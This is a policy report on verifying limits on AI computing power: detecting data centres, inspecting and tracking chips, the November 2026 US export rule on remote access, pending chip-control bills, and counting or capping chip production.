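The best visual clue to a large chip site is its cooling equipment. A site with 10,000 H100s gives off about 10 megawatts of heat, so it needs cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers. The building may cover only 2,000 square metres. In the United States, 43% of commercial buildings larger than about 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 3% of smaller ones, so a row of towers beside a small building stands out in a satellite image.

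Air-cooled chillers are enough to cool 1,000 H100-equivalents, and hospitals, hotels and supermarkets have them too. A cluster of 100 fits in a 12-metre shipping container, and its cooling units look like the packaged air conditioners on 43% of American commercial buildings. Aircraft and drones can take sharper pictures than satellites, but they too can photograph only the outside, and a government can bar them from its airspace.

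Electricity records offer another way to find data centres, which draw nearly the same power day and night. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide above 10 megawatts, which is probably too low. Inspectors would also have to rule out smelters, paper mills, chip factories and cryptocurrency mines, of which the United States alone has at least 137. The estimate rises to between 10,000 and 30,000 for data centres above 0.1 megawatts, and millions of ordinary American businesses have similar loads. Utilities would have to cooperate, and their records would not show an owner who generated power on site.

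Other methods are better at confirming a suspicion than at starting a search. Sensors can pick up vibration from cooling machinery, even underground, but somebody has to place them near the suspected site, and the owner can dampen the vibration. Monitoring internet traffic is of limited use because a training run's heavy data traffic stays almost entirely on cables inside the building, and the owner can disconnect the cluster from the internet altogether.

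These findings suggest that a physical search could support a cap of about 10^26 FLOP far better than one of 10^24. A site small enough to be missed, with fewer than 10,000 H100s, would need more than 290 days to reach 10^26 FLOP. A site with 1,000 H100s could pass the treaty's limit of 10^24 FLOP in a month. Two of the eight proposals set their limit at 10^27 FLOP, which a site with 10,000 H100s would take almost eight years to reach.

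The 10-megawatt threshold may also change, because newer chips do more arithmetic per watt. The same computing power then fits in a smaller building with less cooling equipment, so inspectors looking for 10-megawatt sites might miss a violator's smaller one.

### How good is the evidence on satellites?

The claim that satellites can reliably find sites above 10 megawatts comes largely from one experiment. In 2025 the researcher Joshua Clymer built a program that sorts satellite images into data centres and other buildings. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, it identified every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample and none of the smaller ones.

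Only four sites in the sample were below 10 megawatts, at 0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 megawatts, and one of the smallest was a university cluster. Because the sample contained nothing between 3.2 and 10 megawatts, the real detection limit could lie anywhere in that range, or lower with a better detection program. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that their figure of 10,000 H100-equivalents rests on a single analysis and that intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites.

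A perfect detection rate also does not measure false alarms. In a country with millions of commercial buildings, a program that wrongly flagged one in a thousand would flag thousands by mistake, and inspectors would have to visit them or rule them out in some other way. Success with ordinary data centres does not show how well the program would detect those whose owners had disguised the cooling equipment.

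Epoch AI's map of large data centres is a more practical test of what outsiders can find. Its researchers start from news reports and public documents, then check permits and satellite images. In March 2026 the map covered 26% of the world's AI computing power, though Koopmanschap and Barten give 15%. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that by September the map covered an estimated 44%, at 86 sites.

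Public research can therefore find a large part of the installed base quickly, without any power to compel answers. But how much the map misses is uncertain. Epoch AI's *Methodology* for the map puts coverage at 46% in December, with a 90% confidence interval from 30% to 79%. It also says that while looking for a Meta data centre, the researchers came across Amazon and Microsoft sites they had not known about. Most of the unmapped chips are probably in ordinary data centres whose owners would declare them if the law required it, so a treaty's inspectors would be looking for the few that owners did not declare.

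### A cooperative government and a hostile one

A national government can find a small cluster by ordering owners to report their chips and comparing the reports with sales records from Nvidia, Dell and other suppliers. The treaty's drafters rate mandatory reporting as very useful for clusters as small as 16 H100s, which no satellite could identify. They would also pay people to hand in chips or move them to monitored sites.

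The proposed timetable starts with the largest sites. Inspectors would begin monitoring clusters above 10,000 H100-equivalents on the first day, those above 1,000 by day 10 and those above 100 by day 100. The search for clusters between 16 and 100 would take two years. That conflicts with the draft treaty, which gives countries 120 days to locate and consolidate every cluster above 16.

The order makes sense because most of the world's AI computing power sits in relatively few large data centres, which inspectors could secure quickly. But by the drafters' own argument about absolute numbers, the remaining computing power can still be dangerous. A cluster of 1,000 H100s that stayed hidden until day 100 would have had time for three runs of 10^24 FLOP each.

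If a government is hiding the chips itself, its reports can't be trusted and foreign inspectors have to look for contradictions. The drafters expect even a secret programme's chip purchases to have left a record somewhere. They also rely on whistleblowers, since a data centre needs builders, technicians and suppliers as well as researchers. But a small site employs fewer people, and a government can choose them for their discretion.

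The drafters think that large secret government sites probably do not exist yet, but expect this to change as governments recognise AI's strategic value. If they are right, an early search would have much less to find than a later one. A false declaration would do the most damage between the United States and China, but Koopmanschap and Barten do not analyse how the two countries would check each other's enforcement.

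### What to do with the chips once found

Under the draft treaty, countries would first declare the location, type, number and, where available, serial numbers of the chips in every covered cluster, along with the links between them. They would update the declaration at least every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving any chips. For owners this is mostly paperwork, although it reveals how much computing power they have. Countries have made similar declarations about missiles and chemical weapons factories, but nobody has tried this with AI chips worldwide.

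The next step is to consolidate the chips in monitored sites. Most data centres with more than 10,000 H100-equivalents could stay where they are, with cameras and seals added. Clusters below 1,000 would have to move. Their owners would still own the chips and use them remotely, much as cloud customers do now. Governments might have to build more data-centre space and, in the United States, compensate owners if they took the chips. Consolidation also makes chips easier to disable if a country breaks the agreement. The drafters consider this an advantage, but a government worried about attack may see it as a reason to refuse.

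Inspectors then have to tell permitted work from forbidden work. With the methods of 2025, chips exchange far more data during training than during inference, so sensors on the power supply and network cables can help tell the two apart. Inspectors could also replace fast cables with slow ones that allow only inference. The owner has to let the equipment in and accept the slower cables, which rule out some legitimate work. Both methods suit existing chips because they do not depend on security features inside them. But Koopmanschap and Barten consider it an open question whether such measurements can cover every case, and training methods that need little communication between chips could make slow cables less effective.

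Firmware, the built-in software that runs a chip's basic functions, could report a chip's location or use. Existing chips would need an update, which owners could decline to install. The drafters suggest bundling the new functions with security fixes that owners want anyway. They would not rely on this against a government, which could probably defeat the protections in current chips. They cite an estimate of two to five years to develop mechanisms that could withstand such an opponent, and hope that fitting them to existing chips would take another one or two years. If chips stay in service for only a few years, many of today's would be out of service by then.

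Inspectors can also ask the owner to declare what the chips did, and can then re-run part of the work themselves to see whether the results match. Suppose an owner divides a month's work into 1,000 pieces and lies about 50 of them. Inspectors who re-run 20 pieces at random have more than a one-in-three chance of missing every lie. If they re-run 60, the chance falls below 5%. This check requires the owner to keep detailed records and give somebody access to the code and data, and it works only on chips the owner has declared.

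If none of this gives enough assurance, inspectors can require the owner to switch off the chips, and can then check that they stay off. Barnett treats this as a last resort because it gives up all the benefits of inference. At the rental price of $5.60 per chip per hour, the owner of 10,000 H100s would lose up to $490 million in income if they sat idle for a year.

The less a check disrupts the owner's use of the chips, the less proven it tends to be. Inspectors, cameras and seals have a long record at nuclear sites, and a chip without power cannot train anything. Barnett says that mechanisms for monitoring chips in use must advance beyond prototypes and demonstrations before they can withstand attacks by governments. Koopmanschap and Barten's confidence about declared chips also ultimately depends on the ability to shut a site down. The parties to a treaty signed soon could control the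 chips they had found, but they might have to keep many of them switched off or accept weaker assurance.

### Secrecy, surveillance and suspicion

Military sites are the hardest to open to inspection. Barnett notes that governments may hold many AI chips in sensitive military data centres and refuse to include them. A government that kept its rivals out could not reassure them, even if it had nothing to hide. The draft treaty would allow fewer foreign visits to such sites in exchange for more automatic monitoring. But the automatic methods are the least tested, so the sites that worry rivals most would have the weakest checks.

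Companies would have their own secrets to protect. For training runs above 10^22 FLOP, the draft would require all code and data to be open to supervised inspection, with American and Chinese inspectors on site to approve the run. The inspectors could not take away storage devices or data, but an expert inspector could still remember a useful method. Measuring power and network traffic reveals less, which is a good reason to develop those methods even if inspectors are available.

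The burden on ordinary people depends on how small a cluster the authorities try to find. The International Atomic Energy Agency monitors more than 700 nuclear facilities, which is within the range Koopmanschap and Barten cite for the number of data centres above 10 megawatts. With a threshold of 0.1 megawatts, the number of data centres would be 14 to 43 times the agency's total, not counting other buildings. Finding those sites would require more interviews, undercover operations and checks on sales.

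The treaty's drafters concede that a government could turn such powers to authoritarian ends. They propose limits on the authorities' powers and argue that an unrestrained race to build superintelligence would concentrate power far more. That argument will persuade only those who share their view of where the race is heading. A government that considers the danger smaller or more distant could reasonably monitor only large sites, relying mostly on permits, satellite images and company records.

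Suspicion would remain even if everyone cooperated, because a country cannot prove that it has no hidden chips. The drafters expect the United States and China each to assume that the other is hiding some. Barnett points out that the United States and the Soviet Union accepted intrusive inspections of nuclear sites despite deep distrust. That precedent is encouraging for large data centres, but a missile silo is much easier to recognise than a container of 100 H100s.

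A government that expects an agreement also has a reason to hide chips before the agreement takes effect. At late-2025 shipment levels, diverting 1% of one quarter's output would hide about 45,000 H100-equivalents, enough to complete a 10^26 FLOP training run in about nine weeks.

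## Can controls follow a chip after it has been sold?

To get an export licence, the exporter tells BIS what it wants to send and to whom, and BIS approves or refuses that shipment before the chips leave. American law still applies after delivery, so a foreign buyer needs a licence to resell a controlled chip to China. But American officials have no general right to enter a warehouse in Malaysia, for example, to check that the chip is still there.

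A company barred from buying chips can still get computing power in two ways. It can obtain chips through a reseller or a smuggler, or it can rent the use of chips in a foreign data centre over the internet. Tracking chips can help against smuggling but not against rental, because a rented chip stays where its owner said it would be.

### The scale of smuggling

Nobody can count smuggled chips directly. Epoch AI cites an estimate for 2024 by Grunewald and Fist, who relied largely on press reports and other evidence of individual deals. Their central estimate is 140,000 chips, with a range from 10,000 to several hundred thousand. If 140,000 H100s were in one place and ran at 40% of peak speed, they could complete a training run of 10^26 FLOP in three weeks.

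Licensing policy may affect China's computing power more than smuggling does, because legal sales could be larger. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, report that by May 2026 the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers. That is six times the central estimate for smuggling in 2024, although none of them had shipped by then.

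Criminal cases confirm that smuggling happens but account for little of it. In December 2025 the US Justice Department announced that Alan Hao Hsu and his Houston company, Hao Global, had pleaded guilty to smuggling. According to court documents, Hsu and others exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of H100s and H200s between October 2024 and May 2025. At about $31,000 each, that is about 5,000 chips, less than 4% of the central estimate of chips smuggled in 2024 alone.

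Investigations can also take years. Megaspeed, a Singapore company, rents computing power in Southeast Asian data centres to Chinese customers, and the Commerce Department has investigated whether it diverted Nvidia chips to China. According to ETV Bharat's *Trump Administration Moves To Block China From Indirect Access* (2026), the department opened the case in 2024 and asked Nvidia for sales records in May 2025. Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed the next month. Lau and colleagues report that the department did not add the company to its Entity List, which restricts exports to named firms, until 23 November 2026. A rental business has an ordinary reason to buy thousands of chips, so large orders alone don't show that it is diverting them.

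### How a timed reply bounds a chip's location

A smuggler can falsify an internet address or a satellite-navigation signal, but a timed exchange of messages is harder to fake. A trusted server at a known place sends the chip a random number. The chip combines the number with a secret key stored in its hardware and returns a result that only that chip could have produced. The server measures how long the reply took.

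Signals in optical fibre travel at about two-thirds of the speed of light, or 200 kilometres per millisecond. Suppose a server in Singapore contacts a chip and receives a reply after 8 milliseconds. The signal covered at most 8 × 200 = 1,600 kilometres there and back, so the chip is no more than 800 kilometres away. Hainan, the nearest Chinese province, is nearly 2,000 kilometres from Singapore, and a reply from there would take about 20 milliseconds. A radio link can approach the full speed of light, which would raise the limit to 1,200 kilometres and still rule out Hainan.

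Busy networks and slow software can make a chip look farther away than it is, but never nearer. A relay computer in Singapore would not help a smuggler, because it would still have to fetch the answer from the chip in China. To fool the test, the smuggler would have to extract the chip's secret key and install it in a machine near the server. The test's reliability therefore depends on how well the chip protects its key.

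A slow reply proves very little about a chip's location. A 20-millisecond reply could come from a chip in Hainan or from one in Kuala Lumpur with a badly routed connection, and narrowing the area would take queries from servers in several cities. The test is also weak near borders. Hanoi is roughly 150 kilometres from China, so a server there would need a reply within 1.5 milliseconds to rule China out, and routine delays could take up most of that time.

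A smuggled chip that its new owner keeps offline does not respond, but neither does a chip that is switched off for repairs. A government would have to decide how long a chip could go without responding before its registered owner had to produce it. The method could help a treaty's inspectors confirm that declared chips had not moved, but it could not find undeclared chips, because their owners could keep them offline too.

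### Nvidia's software and the Chip Security Act

In December 2025 Nvidia began offering its customers optional location software, starting with its Blackwell chips. The software estimates a chip's location from the delay in messages between the chip and Nvidia's servers. On 30 November 2026 the company made it compulsory for some buyers. Eastland reported in Business Standard that Nvidia will require "neoclouds" (companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) outside the United States to adopt the software, called Fleet Intelligence, so that the US government can audit where the chips are. The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper, describes the requirement more narrowly, as covering "certain" foreign providers.

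The requirement lets Nvidia notice when a customer's chips disappear, and Nvidia could then refuse to sell that customer more chips. It is less useful once the customer resells the chips, because the new buyer has signed nothing and has no reason to run the software.

The Chip Security Act, a bill before Congress, would direct the Commerce Department to require a location-tracking or inventory-monitoring mechanism for advanced AI chips sent abroad, according to Eastland. The Standard reports that chipmakers would also have to tell the government if they suspected that chips had reached a prohibited user. Because the tracking requirement applies to exports, it would do little about chips already abroad.

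The Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents American chipmakers, opposed the bill in March 2026. It objected to compulsory on-chip mechanisms that were "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" and warned that they could undermine trust in American chips (SIA 2026). Nvidia's announcement weakens the claim that tracking can't be done, but software that a willing customer installs is much easier to build than a mechanism that withstands an owner who wants to defeat it. Foreign buyers may also worry about what else an American reporting function in their hardware could do.

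### How rental became a way around the controls

In October 2023 BIS barred unlicensed exports of advanced chips to any country if they were "for an entity" with its headquarters in China. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) points out that the rule did not specify whether renting out the chips' computing power counted. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) quotes guidance in which BIS had advised that its rules did not cover computing services, because the provider sent the user no goods, software or technology. A Beijing company that could not buy an H100 could therefore apparently rent one in Malaysia.

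Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the largest importers of AI chips. On ChinaTalk's January 2025 podcast *EMERGENCY EDITION*, the industry analyst Dylan Patel said that ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, was a top customer of Oracle's and Google's cloud businesses, and that Malaysia had added around three gigawatts of data-centre capacity in a few years, as much as Meta had worldwide at the start of 2024. Not all of that capacity was for AI or for Chinese customers.

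For the United States, rental is less dangerous than smuggling in one respect, because a data centre can cut off a customer, while nobody outside China can easily switch off a smuggled chip. National Law Review suggests that Chinese companies had less reason to smuggle chips while they could apparently rent them legally. A ban on large rentals could therefore push some of them back to smugglers, which would make tracking more important.

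### What the November 2026 rule requires

BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) took effect on 19 November. It requires a licence to export, re-export or transfer advanced chips when the supplier knows they are going to a data centre anywhere outside the United States that provides, or will provide, a large amount of computing power to companies from certain countries. The threshold is 12,000,000 aggregate TPP, which is about 758 H100s or roughly 330 of Nvidia's newer, faster B200s.

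A company counts as Chinese if its headquarters or its ultimate parent's headquarters are in China, so a Chinese company's subsidiary in Singapore counts too. According to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026), the same test applies to 24 countries under American arms embargoes, including China, Russia and Iran, as well as to Macau.

Separate sites count together if they share resources and workloads as a unified whole. The law firms differ on whether to combine customers' computing power. Katten describes the threshold as applying to each customer separately, while WilmerHale adds up the computing power that all covered companies receive. On WilmerHale's reading, two unrelated Chinese companies renting 400 H100s each from one data centre would together exceed the threshold.

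The rule also covers indirect access. Holland & Knight note that a licence may be needed if a customer from an unrestricted country uses the data centre to train models for a Chinese company or supply models to one. The supplier therefore has to ask about its customers' customers. If the data centre can't or won't provide enough information about its own checks, BIS presumes the supplier knows of a forbidden use, unless the supplier resolves the doubt before going ahead.

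#### Chips that are already installed

The rule covers installed chips by treating a change of use as a new transfer. Suppose a Malaysian data centre owns 2,000 H100s and rents 700 of them to a Chinese company. The rented chips have a combined TPP of 700 × 15,832, or about 11.1 million, which is below the threshold. If the Chinese company rents 100 more, the total rises to 12.7 million, which is above it. The operator then needs a licence for a "transfer (in-country)", even though no chip has been moved or sold.

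This applies even if the operator took no part in importing the chips, according to WilmerHale, and data centres run by American companies are not exempt. Suppliers that ship chips without a licence must warn the recipient in writing that a later change of use may require one.

Data centres already above the threshold on 19 November have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence if they want to continue the service. Otherwise they "face future export restrictions". WilmerHale notes that the rule does not identify the prohibition the licence would lift.

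BIS also claims that some of these arrangements were already illegal, because the 2023 wording covered exports to a data centre abroad if a Chinese company bought the chips or was to use more than half of the computing power remotely. It urges companies that broke this requirement to report themselves. Operators had reason to think the arrangements were legal, because as recently as May 2026 BIS (2026) said that its latest guidance did not require data centres otherwise following the rules to stop using the chips they had. Greenberg Traurig (2026) explain that this guidance confirmed that Chinese-owned buyers outside China needed licences, which is a different matter from renting.

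#### The exemption and the added countries

Computing power used only for commercial recommender systems does not need a licence. These systems choose which products or videos to show a user. The exemption lets a Chinese online shop or social media company keep its ordinary services running abroad, as long as the supplier reports the arrangement to BIS. It does not cover systems that generate text, images or other new content. Katten warns that another passage in the rule seems to give operators serving recommender systems only 90 days before they need a licence, so the exemption's scope is uncertain.

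The same chips can run a recommender system one day and train a language model the next, so to rely on the exemption safely, an operator would need to know something about what its customer is doing as well as who the customer is. A log of the programs that run on the chips would help, but customers may not want to share one.

BIS also introduced a licence requirement based on destination alone for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where it sees a higher risk of diversion. Holland & Knight also lists the United Arab Emirates, with an exception for approved companies, but BIS's summary names only the first five countries. In those five, recipients with an American headquarters or ultimate parent are exempt if the supplier files monthly reports. National Law Review (2026) says the reports must give the parties, the final destination, the product, its TPP and the quantity.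 BIS will learn from them where many new chips first go, but not whether the chips stay there.

### What BIS can check

The number of chips is the easiest part to verify, because an operator knows how many it has assigned to a customer and can show the supplier its records. It is harder to verify who owns the customer, because a Chinese company can rent through a broker or a newly formed firm whose owners are difficult to trace. Use by the customer's own customers is even harder to verify. At each step, one company has to trust a statement from the next, and BIS usually sees those statements only if it asks for the file or investigates.

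The threshold can also miss a job split among several providers, the risk that Tang and Tran's experts raised. Someone who rents 700 H100s from each of ten unconnected providers stays below the limit at each one but has 7,000 in total. At 40% of peak speed, and ignoring losses from slow connections between sites, they could complete 10^25 FLOP in about six weeks. The customer's software might turn the sites into "linked data centers", but the providers might not know about one another.

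BIS depends on cooperation from companies outside the United States, but it can threaten to cut off their supply of new chips. That threat gives an operator a strong reason to comply if it wants to replace its hardware every few years, but less reason if it is content with the chips it has or plans to close after a single large contract.

Host governments could provide a check that does not depend on the operator's word. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) reports that Malaysia plans to make data centres disclose their AI chip imports and power use. A site that declared 10,000 chips but drew enough power for only 2,000 would have to explain the difference. Power use would not show who was renting the chips, so BIS would still need the customer records.

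Under a universal cap, even complete customer records would not be enough, because inspectors would also need to know what the chips were computing, including in the United States.

### Costs and objections

The most immediate burden for operators is finding out who their customers are. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) warns that existing contracts may not entitle operators to the information they need. They may have to renegotiate long-term agreements or interrupt a service while BIS considers a licence. Katten advises operators to demand the right to audit and suspend customers, and tells lenders to check export compliance before financing a data centre. Even companies with no Chinese customers will have to do some of this work, because their suppliers will ask for proof.

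The threshold increases the number of companies affected. WilmerHale calls it "notably low" because the AI Diffusion Rule, the Biden administration's worldwide licensing plan, would have let companies export low-volume orders with more than twice as much computing power without a licence. BIS is accepting comments until 19 January 2027, but companies must comply in the meantime.

The five added countries face different problems. A local cloud company in Malaysia now needs a licence for new chips, while an American-owned competitor there does not. This helps American officials, who have jurisdiction over the competitor's parent company, but it also gives American firms a commercial advantage that host governments have good reason to resent. BIS says it may impose import restrictions or stricter export rules on countries that tolerate evasion, so the five governments are also under pressure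 to police the data centres.

Resistance from allies and industry has changed American policy before. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule, amid what Morrison Foerster describes as protests from companies and American partners and allies. The November rule formally repeals the Diffusion Rule, including its control on model weights. The replacement affects fewer countries, which may make it easier to defend abroad. But Nvidia had already warned in July 2026 that curbs of this kind could have "a material impact on our business".

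It is also unclear whether the 2018 law behind the export rules, which covers goods, software and technology, extends to a computing service provided by a foreign company. BIS had supported a bill that would have given it explicit power over such services, which WilmerHale takes as a sign that the agency thought it needed new legislation. Treating a change of use as a "transfer" is an attempt to keep the rule tied to the hardware. That argument seems stronger for chips that an exporter is about to ship than for chips that have been in the same foreign building for two years.

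### What Congress has passed

None of the bills that would strengthen these controls had become law by 4 December 2026. Congressional leaders had agreed to put three of them into the annual defence bill, the National Defense Authorization Act, but had not yet published the final text.

| Bill | What it would do | Status on 4 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI OVERWATCH Act | Block sales of the most advanced chips to China and restrict remote access to them | Approved for inclusion in the defence bill |
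| Chip Security Act | Require tracking of AI chips sent abroad | Approved for inclusion in the defence bill |
| MATCH Act | Tighten controls on chip-making equipment | Approved for inclusion in the defence bill |
| Remote Access Security Act | Give the Commerce Department explicit power over remote access | Passed by the House only |

The three measures seem to have a good chance of becoming law. Eastland notes that Congress has passed the defence bill every year for half a century, and that the measures had survived the stage at which the White House usually lobbies for changes. But MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate* reports that the House passed its version by only 219 votes to 206 in July, and that the Senate failed to open debate on its own version.

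Reports also differ on how long the AI OVERWATCH Act would block sales. Lau and colleagues describe a permanent ban in a revised version that circulated in November, while Eastland, writing a few days later, gives a period of at least 18 months. The difference matters because an 18-month ban on today's best chips could end when they are a generation old, and Chinese companies might then be able to buy them in quantity.

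According to *US extends AI chip controls to cloud access* (Li, 2026), the House passed the Remote Access Security Act in mid-January 2026. The bill will lapse when the present Congress ends in January 2027 unless the Senate also passes it. The remote-access provisions of the AI OVERWATCH Act could then settle some of the doubts about the November rule, but how many depends on whether the final text covers chips already in foreign data centres.

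## Can future chip production be counted, capped or denied?

AI chips are easiest to count before they are sold, while they are still in a few factories, most of them in Taiwan and South Korea. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) reports that in 2023 fewer than two dozen factories made chips at the most advanced sizes, below 14 nanometres. A government that wants to control future chips can count or cap what these factories produce, or deny particular countries the tools and parts that the factories use.

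### How an AI chip is made

Chip production starts with design software, which engineers at companies such as Nvidia and Huawei use to lay out billions of transistors and check that the circuit will work. Synopsys, Cadence and Siemens supply most of this software. An authority could count the licences they sell but would learn little about how many chips are made, because one design can be used to make a thousand chips or a million.

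A factory, or fab, then prints the design onto discs of silicon called wafers. Lithography machines project the pattern with light, one layer at a time. The finest patterns need extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, and only the Dutch company ASML makes machines that use it. ASML and Japan's Nikon make the older immersion machines, which project deep ultraviolet (DUV) light through water. All these machines are large and expensive and need regular servicing, so an authority could keep a register of every one.

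Between exposures, other machines add, etch and measure thin layers of material. Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA in the United States and Tokyo Electron in Japan are the main suppliers. TSMC owns most of the relevant fabs. An inspector at one of them could count the wafers entering and leaving the production line.

High-bandwidth memory (HBM) comes from separate factories. IFP's *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026) puts SK Hynix and Micron's combined market share at close to 80%. Samsung has most of the rest, so the shipping records of three companies would cover nearly every stack.

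Advanced packaging joins the processor and its memory on a shared base. Almost all leading American AI chips go through TSMC's version, CoWoS, and an inspector could count the finished packages. A testing company then powers up each package and records whether it works and how fast it runs. ASE and Amkor are the largest independent firms that package and test chips. Because testers handle every chip individually, testing is a natural point to enter each chip's serial number in a register.

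### Counting chips from wafers

An inspector who knows how many wafers a fab has started can estimate how many chips should come out:

working chips = wafers started × chips per wafer × yield

Yield is the share of chips that work. A standard wafer has room for about 60 processors the size of the H200's. If a fab starts 10,000 wafers and 70% of the chips work, it produces about 420,000 working chips (10,000 × 60 × 0.7).

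If the fab instead declares a yield of 65%, its declared output is 390,000 chips, and 30,000 are missing from the record. At 40% of peak speed, the missing chips could complete a training run of 10^26 FLOP in about three months. Understating the yield by one percentage point hides 6,000 chips, which could complete a run of 10^24 FLOP in less than five days.

Inspectors would struggle to catch such an error by looking at the fab alone. Yields improve over the months after a new process starts, and fabs treat them as trade secrets. A fab can also make a chip with a small defect usable by switching off the faulty part, so the measured yield depends on what counts as working.

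Inspectors can check the declared figure against the memory makers' records. Each H200 carries six stacks of HBM, so 420,000 chips need 2.52 million stacks, while the declared 390,000 need only 2.34 million. The packager would have to explain what happened to the other 180,000 stacks. It could claim to have ruined them, but that would be 7% of all the stacks it received, and inspectors could ask to see the scrap.

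Package counts are a weaker check on processor counts than they seem, because TSMC often both makes the processors and packages them. Memory counts come from other companies in other countries, so anyone falsifying the records would need those companies' help. This check would be much weaker for the supply chain China is building, where one government has authority over the fab, the packager and the memory maker. Memory records would also miss chips that don't use HBM, such as gaming cards.

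### Tracking, capping and denying

Tracking means following every new chip to a known site. Koopmanschap and Barten describe a regime that records each chip from the fab through packaging and testing to its installation in a monitored data centre, and that halts production at any fab where this is impossible. Six of the eight proposals they compare include production tracking. Only three include inspections of fabs, so the others depend on what the fabs report. Tracking does not limit the number of chips and causes little loss of output, so companies have less reason to resist it than a cap.

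A production cap limits how many chips the factories may make. Only two of the eight proposals include one. The cap would need to limit total processing performance (TPP) or a similar measure, because a cap on chips or memory stacks would allow more computing power with every new design. For example, an H200 uses six memory stacks, while Nvidia's newer B200 uses eight of the same type. A cap of 800,000 stacks would therefore allow 133,000 H200s or 100,000 B200s, but the B200s would have 1.7 times as much computing power in total.

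A cap on output also lets the stock of chips keep growing. In late 2025, factories were shipping about 18 million H100-equivalents a year. If the stock was 34 million in September 2026 (the lower of the two estimates given earlier), capping output at the late-2025 rate would still let the stock grow by more than half in the first year.

Shortages already act as an unintended cap on chip production. IFP reports that TSMC's chief executive said demand for its 3-nanometre wafers was three times capacity, that all three memory makers had sold out their 2026 output, and that new HBM factories at SK Hynix and Micron will not reach mass production before 2027. Anyone trying to exceed a cap by building new capacity would face the same delays.

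A cap that prevented the sale of 100,000 H200s would cost sellers $2.7 billion to $3.4 billion in revenue, based on IFP's prices of $27,000 to $34,000 per chip. TSMC could recover some of this by using the freed capacity to make phone chips, because its 3- to 5-nanometre processes share 85 to 90% of their tools. But a fab can also switch from phone chips back to AI chips, so inspectors would have to watch both kinds of production.

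Denial means withholding tools and parts from a particular country without limiting production elsewhere. It requires agreement only among the countries that supply those tools and parts, whereas a worldwide cap also requires China's consent. This helps explain why governments have tried denial but not caps.

### What the United States withholds

The United States applies its controls on tools for making advanced chips to foreign companies through the foreign direct product rule, under which it claims authority over goods made abroad with American technology, software or tools. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS)'s *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) extended that claim to foreign tools containing components, such as chips, that nobody could make without American technology. BIS wanted to hold back China's effort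 to build an "independent and controllable" chip industry.

The same rule introduced the controls on HBM. They took effect on 2 December 2024, but exporters did not have to comply until 31 December, which gave Chinese buyers four weeks to add to their stocks.

The rule treats a licence key for design software like the software it unlocks. Without that provision, a Chinese company with an old copy could have kept using it by renewing the key. The United States went further in late May 2025, when it told Synopsys, Cadence and Siemens to stop selling design software to China without an export licence. It withdrew the order in early July as part of a trade deal in which China agreed to resume exports of rare earths. An interruption of several weeks does little harm to a company that already has working software, but gives it a strong reason to look for a Chinese replacement.

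#### Foundries and their customers

Foundries such as TSMC are fabs that make chips to other companies' designs. A Chinese designer that cannot buy an H100 might order a similar chip from TSMC through a front company. In 2024, silicon from TSMC turned up in a Huawei AI chip, although US rules had barred TSMC from supplying Huawei since 2020.

Until January 2025, foundries relied heavily on what the customer told them about a chip's performance. BIS had advised them to be suspicious of any design with more than 50 billion transistors and HBM, but found that chips with fewer transistors could also exceed the performance limits. A customer could order a chip with just under 50 billion transistors and have another company package it into a more powerful product. Contracts might also forbid the foundry from examining the design file.

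Since its January 2025 rule, BIS has presumed that an advanced logic chip is a controlled AI chip unless the foundry can show otherwise (BIS, 2025). The foundry can ship the chip without a licence if BIS has approved the designer, if the designer has its headquarters in Taiwan or certain friendly countries and agrees to report on its orders, or if an approved packager vouches for the finished chip. Since April 2026, a designer that qualifies by the location of its headquarters must also have applied for BIS approval.

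BIS chose technical criteria that companies can check for themselves. A foundry knows which process it used, and the packager can tell it how many transistors the final product contains. Production accounting needs the same facts, so the rule has already created part of the paperwork for a wider count.

The November 2026 rule on remote access narrows these exceptions. According to National Law Review, a packager's assurance is no longer enough if the designer or its ultimate parent is in China, another country on the US lists of security concern, or one of the five newly controlled countries, which include Malaysia and Singapore. Such a designer generally needs its own approval or authorisation. This makes front companies less useful but also subjects honest chip designers in Southeast Asia to more checks.

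### What the MATCH Act would add

Dutch and Japanese companies such as ASML and Tokyo Electron can still service machines in Chinese fabs where American companies may not. ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?* calls this a major gap, because some of these fabs are known to make advanced chips. The MATCH Act, one of the bills that congressional leaders agreed to put into the defence bill, is meant to close it.

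According to Tom's Hardware's *Congress moves to strip the DoC of chip-export discretion*, the version introduced in April 2026 banned sales of immersion DUV machines to anyone in China. It also named five Chinese companies (SMIC, CXMT, YMTC, Hua Hong and Huawei) whose fabs would lose access to tools, spare parts and servicing. Allies had 150 days to adopt equivalent rules.

Later that month, a House committee considered a replacement text, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 8170* (2026). It would give American agencies 90 days to list "key chokepoint" tools, which China and other countries of concern cannot make in volume to the market leader's standard. Agencies would also list the Chinese fabs that make advanced chips. If allies had not matched American controls within 240 days, the Commerce Department would have to apply its own rules to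 their companies, including for servicing. A foreign tool could fall under those rules if it contained any American content. The department could extend the deadline once, by 60 days, but only after weighing the risk that China would use the time to stockpile.

It is unclear which terms will survive. In late November, EconoTimes' *Dutch Government Pushes Back on Proposed U.S. Limits on China's Access* (2026) still gave the allies' deadline as 150 days. ChinaTalk expected the bill to make controls almost permanent because no president could undo them alone, but the April replacement expires after five years.

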